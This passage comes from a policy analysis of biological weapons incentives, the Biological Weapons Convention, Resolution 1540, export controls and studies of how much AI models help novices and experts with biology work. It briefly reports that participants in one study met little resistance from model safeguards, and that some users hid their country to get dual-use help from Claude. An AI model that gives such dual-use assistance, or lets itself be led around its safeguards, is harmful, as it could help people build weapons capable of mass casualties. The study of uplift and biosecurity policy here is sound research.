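With the new data, having nuclear weapons no longer makes a significant difference to whether a state starts pursuing biological weapons. Poor Toulabi says the same of pursuing nuclear weapons, but in his results without the controls, states pursuing them were about 2.6 times as likely to start pursuing biological ones, a significant result. He also reports that national income had no substantive effect. However, the model measures income per person in single dollars, so a ratio that rounds to 1 for each extra dollar could still mean a large difference between a poor country and a rich one. His work removes the main statistical support for the "poor man's atomic bomb" but does not quite disprove the idea.

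Both studies have very few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries ever pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time. They did so in 60 of the more than 7,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so a handful of errors can change the result.

Poor Toulabi found that BWC members were about a fifth as likely as non-members to start pursuing biological weapons in a given year. Some of that gap probably reflects who joined, since a government with no interest in the weapons gives up nothing by signing. States protected by a nuclear-armed ally were also less likely to start, which suggests that a strong state can reduce demand for biological weapons as well as restrict their supply.

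In a separate comparison of cases, Poor Toulabi found that states seeking chemical or biological weapons for security reasons often faced a rival that had such weapons or stronger conventional forces. Few were responding to a nuclear-armed enemy. If this pattern holds, stopping one state from getting these weapons may remove a rival's reason to seek them. But the comparison covers both kinds of weapon, and chemical programmes were more common, so the pattern may be weaker for biological weapons alone.

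### What the Soviet Union gained by breaking the ban

The Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal and still expanded its biological weapons programme after 1969. It built a network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people, using a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1975 it became one of the three depositaries of the BWC, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents, alongside the United States and Britain. Poor Toulabi judges that only the Soviet and American programmes ever aimed to cause casualties on a nuclear scale and had the size and skill to do so.

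In 1992, Russia gave other BWC members an account of the Soviet programme. As Meselson describes it in the PBS interview, the Soviet leadership knew in 1969 that it was well behind the United States, and it decided to build large factories that could produce weapons when Moscow gave the order. Meselson sees a loophole, because the treaty bans making and stockpiling the weapons but does not mention building factories for them. The loophole would not excuse the programme as a whole, which also developed weapons.

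Other states' compliance with the BWC gave the Soviet Union a lead over its main rival, which had destroyed its stocks and confined itself to defensive research. The treaty also gave the Soviet Union's neighbours a reason not to start their own programmes. In the earlier formula, the Soviet Union gained some advantage over rivals (A) without losing the value of access to its own weapons scientists (W). A state that can cheat without getting caught may therefore gain more from a ban than a state that obeys it.

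It is hard to find any use that the Soviet Union made of this lead. A secret programme could not deter anyone. In a war with the United States, a biological attack would have brought nuclear retaliation if the Americans worked out who was responsible. The American staff paper of 1969 called the threat of Soviet biological weapons use during or after a nuclear exchange "credible but tenuous". The remaining benefit was the option to use the weapons, which required large amounts of money and the work of many skilled biologists, and which the Soviet Union never exercised against the West.

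The programme also killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, Meselson and a team that included Russian investigators mapped where the victims had been. Their findings confirmed the leak, which Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* calls the deadliest confirmed laboratory leak in history. This was blowback, meaning harm that a weapon does to the side that made it, and it happened in peacetime without anyone deciding to use the weapon. The leak also strengthened American suspicions that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

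The Soviet leaders' reasons for thinking this worthwhile are still uncertain, but Meselson offers three guesses. They may have thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick to keep them in second place after the United States had finished testing its own weapons. They may have believed him and continued anyway, as insurance against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. Or a small part of the government may have kept the programme going with little scrutiny, as had happened in the United States, where nobody carefully reviewed the programme for more than 15 years before 1969. Meselson finds this last explanation somewhat appealing. If it is right, we can learn little from the programme about what the Soviet state as a whole stood to gain, because the people running it were not weighing the disadvantages for everyone else.

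Wampler partly supports the first guess. Senate investigators revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have hardened Soviet suspicions, but they came too late to explain an expansion already under way. Tucker's history of the renunciation, *A Farewell to Germs*, also covers consequences that the Nixon administration did not intend.

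The Soviet case shows the weakness of a ban without inspection. Countries that obeyed the BWC kept relying on it while the Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, was breaking it on a huge scale. But the United States would not necessarily have been safer if it had kept its own biological weapons. Those weapons had not stopped the Soviet Union from stepping up its programme in the 1960s, and keeping them would have given Soviet officials a better excuse for the programme.

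### Resolution 1540 and the agreement to stop non-state actors

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 showed that the danger from a state's laboratories can reach people outside them. Wampler cites early reports that the powder closely resembled what the American military had made before 1969. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick had sent the letters, but he died before any trial. The BWC requires its members to ban such activity on their territory, but many had not passed adequate laws, and some countries had not joined. In early 2004, the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network made the same gap obvious for nuclear technology.

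The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. It rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC. States must not support non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that stop such actors from making, possessing, transporting or using them. States must also account for and physically protect related materials, and control what crosses their borders. Related materials include equipment and technology, but which items are covered depends largely on international arrangements and national control lists, so a government has some freedom to decide whether a given piece of software counts.

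China, Russia and the United States could agree on Resolution 1540 partly because it required little of them. They already had export controls and laws on dangerous pathogens, as did most members of the Australia Group, an informal group of supplier states. The resolution's main prohibition applies to people acting without a government's lawful authority, so it doesn't cover a state's own weapons scientists. It also didn't subject laboratories to foreign inspection. Three years earlier, the United States had rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the BWC, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Several countries objected to the Security Council making law for the whole world, including Pakistan, which was then a Council member but still voted in favour.

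Governments have met the resolution's reporting requirement better than its other requirements. More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution. The reports mostly list laws, and a law against stealing pathogens does little if nobody inspects the laboratories. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and the committee cannot punish a state that falls short. The committee's 2016 review found progress overall but fewer controls for biological materials than for nuclear and chemical ones. Some governments lack the money or trained staff, and others may see bioterrorism as a problem for richer countries.

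The rivals' agreement that terrorists should not have biological weapons has lasted through very bad relations. On 2 November 2022, the Security Council voted down Russia's proposal to investigate its accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Four weeks later, the same 15 governments unanimously extended the 1540 committee's mandate to 2032.

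Nobody knows how many attacks the resolution has prevented. Terrorists have not carried out a mass-casualty biological attack since 2004, but they had not carried one out before then either. Meselson noted in his PBS interview, which predates the anthrax letters, that even where terrorism was common, the attackers used explosives. They may have lacked the skill or the desire to use biological weapons, and in either case laws against possession would have made little difference.

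## Whom does AI help to make a biological weapon, and by how much?

If lack of skill was the main thing keeping terrorists from using biological weapons, AI could make attacks more likely. How much more likely depends on who uses it. A person with no training, a biologist with a grudge and a government laboratory lack different things, so a model that helps one a great deal may hardly help another. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know each user's uplift, meaning how much more that user can do with AI than without it.

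Bengio and colleagues explain that a trial in which volunteers make a biological weapon might break national security laws or even the BWC, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. They usually compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Data on how governments use AI is often classified. As a result, there is much more evidence about novices than about trained biologists, and almost none about state programmes.

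### What the virology test measures

Many warnings about novices cite the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which need images. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material.

The experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, add that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up. The format explains much of the low score, because each question has between four and ten statements and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. An expert who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question completely right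 only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Beating the experts on this test is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model could replace an expert in a laboratory. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews tests of this kind and focuses mainly on how far their scores are from an estimate of real-world risk.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. They recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between using AI and using only the internet. They also recruited 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program, most of whom did a single longer task with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

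Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They had expert scores for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four. The AI often did better alone, so the novices were not using the models' full capability. The models' safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work.

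The study has some weaknesses. Ten people did all the written tasks, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found test questions posted online. More importantly, participants worked only on computers, so the study didn't test whether they could keep cells alive.

Earlier results were very different. In an exercise that the research institute RAND published in 2024, teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, and those with the language models of the time did no better than those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025 partly because its own trials with novices had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they lacked definitive evidence that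 their models had become dangerous enough to need the safeguards and added them as a precaution, so their decisions don't show how large the uplift was.

### Novices in a laboratory

One of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, recalls that o3's score on the virology test left open whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and the small ones had ten participants or fewer.

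*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

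The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, as the designers assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Central tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Central tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

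*Share of participants who succeeded in the Active Site trial.*

Only nine people completed the central tasks, five without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

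They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. The pooled results suggest that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures even when they did not finish. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, they reached the step more often than people without AI did. The trial is thus better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, at least for the models of mid-2025.

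During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource.

Even the successful participants did not show that they could make a virus on their own. Active Site gave them a working laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask them to join the steps into one continuous process. A terrorist would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process in secret.

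### How much of the failure was the models' fault?

Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks in the trial. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) disagree in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56. The true rate may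 be lower, because people who chose wrongly might also have made more mistakes in the lab.

Choosing the pieces of DNA is a computational task, and the mid-2025 models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, although the trial would still have to show that better advice leads to better laboratory work.

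In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

### Tacit knowledge

The argument about the trial continues an older one about tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses the Soviet anthrax weapon as its main example. Soviet scientists designed the weapon at an institute in Russia and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce it until some of the designers came to work with them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process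 to local conditions. Production took five years to achieve, and the result still differed from the original.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, uses "tacit knowledge" to mean more than manual skill. Some of it belongs to a team, and largely disappears when the team breaks up. Some comes from the way an organisation works. A weapon also has to go through production, processing, testing and delivery, each of which requires different skills, and somebody has to make the stages fit together. She adds that novices cannot tell when a model is wrong, which is roughly what happened to the participants who used the wrong DNA. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University thinks people who assess biological threats concentrate too much on the AI technology itself, and too little on combining the strengths of people and machines.

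Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups easy skills with difficult ones. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The Active Site trial supports their claim that beginners can learn basic skills quickly, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be difficult. It does not support the claim about misuse, because no participant had to produce, process or deliver a weapon.

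Another reply is that models can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a virus in a test case. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the Active Site trial. Participants had newer models and a supplied laboratory but mostly failed to produce a harmless virus, so novices seem to need more than good instructions.

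AI may also reduce the need for know-how by doing the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the equipment. However, people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work.

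Models are also getting better at the judgement that laboratory work requires. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and results from failed experiments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its models still fall short in some areas.

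The tacit-knowledge objection is now weaker for individual laboratory procedures than for complete weapons. Automation still requires expertise, but mostly from the people who build and maintain the laboratory. It therefore helps anyone who can use such a laboratory much more than it helps a terrorist who can't get access to one.

### Trained people outside government

The people who have come closest to mass-casualty biological terrorism had scientific expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with trained scientists among its members, tried and failed to kill people with biological weapons, and used nerve gas in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001 worked in a biodefence laboratory.

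A trained biologist can ask a model precise questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why AI has sped up the work of professional scientists but did little for the novices in their study. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to plan tasks related to biological threats. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant.

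Newer models appear to help experts more. In 2026, Anthropic published trials of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates worked on virology procedures and on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

These were planning exercises, and how much AI helps trained people in the lab is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues say that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or gives beginners abilities they lacked. The disagreement matters because many people are trained. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Almost none of these graduates will want to make a weapon,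 but a government that restricts AI only for beginners would not restrict the few who do.

A small trained group would still face difficulties that AI does little to solve. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit people, discuss problems and learn from mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even the threat of discovery can make a covert programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records, citing Aum Shinrikyo as an example. But AI might let such a group manage with fewer members, which would make it harder for police to find.

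### State programmes and biological AI tools

State weapons scientists already have training, equipment and protection from the police, so they gain little from a model that explains standard procedures. They could gain much more from one that helps with research at the limits of current knowledge.

Developers have started to test for abilities that matter mainly to experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it has to develop new methods in computational biology. A third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone with harmless organisms. Most of these abilities would be of little use to a beginner but might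 help a well-equipped weapons laboratory.

Biological AI tools could help more, because they can produce designs that no expert would have thought of. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first time generative AI had designed a whole genome. The experiment did not show that the method would work for viruses that infect people. Bengio and colleagues also report that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than the natural versions, but someone would still have to build the pathogen, and it might not work.

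The debate in 2026 has been partly about how to respond to such work. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats the creation of new viruses with AI as a reason to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective AI-enabled weapon.

People outside governments can also get these tools. The survey by Webster and colleagues implies that about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and open to anyone. Few tools have any safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have not thoroughly tested many of the safeguards that do exist.

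AI agents make biological AI tools easier for beginners to use, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that they also let experts test many more designs. Agents may also make closed tools easier to copy. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited published information. If they can, a state that keeps a tool secret for its own experts may soon lose its advantage.

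Public evidence that state weapons scientists use AI is limited. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure of five cases. In each, people concealed which country they were in and sought Claude's help with work that could make a toxin or pathogen more dangerous. Hiding a country does not prove that a user works for its government.

It is also unclear how much AI would increase states' interest in biological weapons. In 1969, American officials objected that the weapons were slow to take effect, unpredictable and hard to control, and faster production would not address those objections. But if AI tools let scientists design agents with more predictable effects, a government might value its programme more, which would raise W in the earlier formula.

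### What this means for states' incentives

When AI helps novices, the chance of attack (p0 in the formula) rises for every state, with or without a weapons programme, which makes this the best case for cooperation.

Whether restriction is worth its cost depends on the size of the uplift. Suppose that terrorists would have a 2% chance of carrying out a biological attack in the next ten years without AI, and that an attack would again cost a state $1 trillion. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.4, the central estimate from the Active Site trial, it would rise to 2.8%. A restriction that prevented this increase would avoid an expected loss of $8 billion, twice the $4 billion cost in the earlier example. At the top of the trial's range, 2.62, the chance would be about 5.2% and the restriction would avoid about $32 billion. At the bottom of the range, AI would hinder the attackers, so the state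 would pay for the restriction without avoiding any expected loss.

These figures probably overstate what can be learned from the trial. A multiplier for one laboratory task may not apply to a whole attack, and the forecasters expected even fivefold uplift to only double the chance of an outbreak. Restrictions also would not remove all the help AI gives, since capable open-weight models are already available. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later models give better advice. If a government waits for proof that models give novices large uplift, those models may have already spread by the time it gets that proof.

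If AI helps only experts, states have less reason to agree on restrictions. Countries with many scientists, good laboratories and access to the best models would gain the most from that help. A supplier state would want to give it to its own biodefence researchers and deny it to its rivals' military laboratories, so restriction would do more for A, its advantage over rivals, than for its safety from terrorists. Its rivals would have the opposite interest. A country with few laboratories might see a restriction as a way to keep it behind in medicine without much reducing the danger it faces.

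Experts outside government complicate this division, because a skilled insider with a grudge threatens the state that trained him as well as its enemies. States could therefore still agree to check who uses the most capable tools, if the checks cover individuals and exempt government laboratories. These checks would be easier to accept for the same reason that Resolution 1540 was, but they would not limit how much AI helps state weapons programmes.

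Whether AI's help to novices or to experts matters more may change over time. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers for novices the most immediate danger. In the trials so far, AI helped novices a lot with written tasks but much less in the laboratory, while the trials of experts covered only planning. If better models and automated laboratories let novices do as well in the laboratory as they do on written tasks, governments will have more reason to cooperate, but many more people will already have the help that governments want to restrict.

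## Do states without biological weapons programmes gain from restriction?

Most states have no biological weapons programme, so they give up no weapon when their scientists lose access to a model. The argument that they gain from restriction is that an outbreak caused by someone else could hurt them badly, that AI makes such an outbreak more likely, and that restricting access reduces the danger enough to justify the lost research and the expense of checking users.

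Almost by definition, these states give up no weapon, so W is zero in the earlier formula. But many have biodefence laboratories, whose scientists want the most capable models for work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. Some governments may also want to keep the option of starting a weapons programme later, and a restriction on everyone would make that option less valuable.

Restriction protects these states from some biological dangers better than others. It works best against terrorists, who mostly have to use other people's models. A rival government may have its own models, which a foreign supplier cannot withhold. Trusted access would do little to prevent laboratory accidents, because they happen in the kind of institution a developer would approve. Natural epidemics would start in other countries with or without AI, and AI may help doctors end them sooner. A restriction that slows vaccine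 research therefore leaves every country more exposed to them.

The trials with novices and biologists do not establish how much AI increases the likelihood of an attack. Whether a state gains more than it loses from restriction also depends on whether it develops the leading models, buys them from abroad, or lacks the laboratories and medicines that the models might help to provide.

### Shutting out terrorists or shutting out rivals

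The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants, Kyle Chan argues that both countries have an interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI for attacks. They are also well placed to do so, since their companies develop most of the best models.

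Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, exchange information about people who have tried to misuse them, and set up a hotline for emergencies. The hotline would help if a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's work. The guidelines are meant to stop "safety arbitrage", in which terrorists refused by one country's models use the other's instead. American safeguards protect Americans less if Chinese models lack them, and vice versa, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other's safeguards to work.

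The Chinese participants broadly agree. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, writes that the aim should be to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, not to constrain either country's AI development. He thinks action by two countries is not enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Qi Haotian wants any restrictions to leave room for economic development, particularly in poorer countries. The American Michael O'Hanlon warns that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear plants, and that such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers stop directing advanced technologies against one another.

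Chan writes that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons "at an expert level", which goes well beyond what the laboratory trials have found. But his proposals would take so little effort that they are worthwhile even if the danger is much smaller. Several leading developers already filter dangerous biological requests, so common guidelines would require few changes from them. China has also accepted similar limits on trade. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024), which argued for cooperation earlier, notes that China's lists of controlled chemicals match those of the Australia Group of supplier states, to which China does not belong.

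Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under Barack Obama, responded to an Anthropic report on suspicious biological research by calling for developers to give only trusted researchers access to AI capable of such work. He said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, which "makes it imperative that we deny their researchers access" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times, September 2026).

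Weber may have meant only those countries' weapons scientists, but a developer that cannot tell them from other biologists would have to refuse everyone. His claim about China is also stronger than that of the State Department, which reported only a concern about compliance.

Under Chan's guidelines, American and Chinese models would refuse the same dangerous requests, and a vaccine researcher in Shanghai could keep using an American model for ordinary work. A ban on Chinese researchers would exclude her because of her country. It would hinder Chinese weapons scientists less, if there are any, because they can use Chinese models. Russia and North Korea have weaker AI industries and might lose more from a ban, but their scientists could also use Chinese models unless China refused them. To make the ban work against Russia and North Korea, the United States would therefore need help from China,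 which the ban also targets.

For the United States, denying terrorists access to AI models is a safer policy than banning whole countries, because it has relatively few drawbacks and gives China a reason to cooperate. A ban on whole countries could still be worthwhile if American models were far ahead of the alternatives and gave real help to weapons scientists. A narrower option would be to check individual users everywhere and refuse access to military institutes in states suspected of having biological weapons programmes. Most civilian researchers would keep access, but developers would still have to detect military work done at a university or by someone hiding their location.

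### What Article X promises poorer states

A poor country with frequent outbreaks may have more to fear from diseases it already has than from a biological attack. If AI could help its scientists develop a test or a vaccine, its government will ask what it gets in return for giving up that help.

Article X of the BWC gives such governments a legal argument. Members have a right to exchanges for peaceful purposes and undertake to facilitate them. They must also apply the treaty in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

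*BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with 48 diplomats and other experts from 26 countries, traces the wording of Article X to a 1971 draft by the Soviet Union's allies, which closely followed the language of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside the Cold War alliances then added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying new discoveries. Article X gave states that had never considered having biological weapons another reason to join. These states gave up very little by signing, so they may see access to biology as the main benefit.

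Members have disagreed for decades about how much this promise covers. Many diplomats from poorer and non-aligned countries told the researchers that development was a core part of the treaty. One described a "grand bargain" in which states renounce biological weapons and receive access to biological tools. Diplomats from richer countries more often saw the BWC as a security treaty, under which help should focus on deliberate outbreaks and on passing the necessary laws. One expert thought Article X was originally meant only to keep the treaty from obstructing legitimate work.

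Article X seems to require more than not obstructing exchange, since members must "facilitate" it, but it sets no amount, and no court or committee decides whether a member has done enough. Article III also forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Most of the diplomats interviewed described the two articles as complementary. A supplier could therefore refuse to share a dangerous AI tool without breaking Article X, but would find it harder to justify refusing a hospital a tool that posed little risk.

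Poorer countries ask for more help than others offer. *BWC Article X* counts 76 requests and 30 offers in the database that treaty members set up to match donors with recipients. The requests were mostly for equipment, technology and stronger health systems, while the offers leaned towards non-proliferation and help with national laws. None of the people interviewed could name a partnership formed through the database, although the treaty's small secretariat has arranged some directly. The shortage does not show that export controls are to blame, since meeting most of the requests would cost donors money even without controls.

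The World Health Organization's members are negotiating a similar exchange. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for completing the negotiations. If a country hands over its samples but cannot use the AI tools that turn them into vaccines, it will depend even more on other countries keeping their side of the agreement.

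### How the Australia Group began and what it controls

The dispute over Article X has centred on the Australia Group, which began as a response to chemical weapons. According to the Australia Group's *History*, UN investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought some ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries then began to control exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get round them. At Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to coordinate their controls. The group added biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence emerged that weapons programmes had diverted dual-use materials. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, the group decided in June 2002 to cover terrorists as well as states.

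The Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. It maintains five lists of goods, which Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, sets out:

- ingredients for chemical weapons
- dual-use chemical plants and equipment, with related technology and software
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software
- pathogens and toxins that affect people or animals
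- pathogens that affect plants

Members of the Australia Group require exporters to get a licence for anything on the Group's lists, but the arrangement is not legally binding and each government decides for itself whether to grant one. The Group's *Background Paper*, written when it had 30 countries, describes these as licensing rules and not automatic bans. Members refuse a licence only if they have a particular concern that someone will divert the goods to a weapons programme. Under a "no undercut" policy, a member should not simply sell what another member has refused to supply.

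### Are the Group's controls discriminatory?

Some BWC members have long argued that the Australia Group unfairly burdens poorer countries and those outside Western alliances. The Group's members choose who may join and write rules that affect everyone who buys from them, and critics compare it to a cartel. China has taken up the complaint at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Brockmann attributes the resolutions' wide support to several older grievances, including sanctions and specific licence refusals, which many developing countries treat as one problem.

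The Group's members reply that their controls make trade possible, because suppliers are more willing to sell sensitive equipment to buyers they trust not to pass it on. Australia Group (2026), the chair's statement from the June 2026 meeting in Paris, says that members want to help legitimate industries grow and that the lists are public for anyone to use. The secretariat says in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* that the Group's activities "do not hinder legitimate trade". Another defence is that the controls help members keep their treaty promises. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, calls the Group a practical way to do this.

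Some evidence supports the members' side. Most states that have introduced export controls since Resolution 1540, including many non-members, use some version of the Group's lists. In the interviews for *BWC Article X*, support for export controls was broad in both rich and poor countries, and several interviewees, including some from non-aligned countries, said controls made cooperation easier. However, the interviewees were not a representative sample, and 13 delegations declined to take part.

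The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Members do not publish their reasons for refusing a licence, so a buyer may not know what to fix or how to contest the decision. Almost any advanced biological equipment could be misused, so a government can nearly always cite security when it wants to refuse a licence for commercial or political reasons. Decisions can be unfair even if the lists are the same for every country, and outsiders have no good way to check.

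Some countries want the BWC to have its own system of export controls, or a body to hear appeals against export refusals. Supplier states object that this would take a national security decision out of their hands, and that a system requiring everyone's consent would be weak. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that at talks in Geneva in August 2026, importing countries still wanted to be able to challenge refusals, while exporters insisted on their sovereign right to decide. On the last day, delegates agreed on part of a text on restrictions, mostly by recalling what earlier conferences had said, and left another part open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the issue as still "deeply contested". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

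The Group cannot prove that its controls work. Its background paper says the controls have clearly made chemical weapons more expensive to acquire, but it says only that members hope for similar results with biological weapons. It also concedes that export licensing cannot be a complete barrier in the longer term. For a poorer state, the safety benefit of joining in is therefore uncertain, while a refused licence is an obvious loss.

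### Middle powers that import their AI

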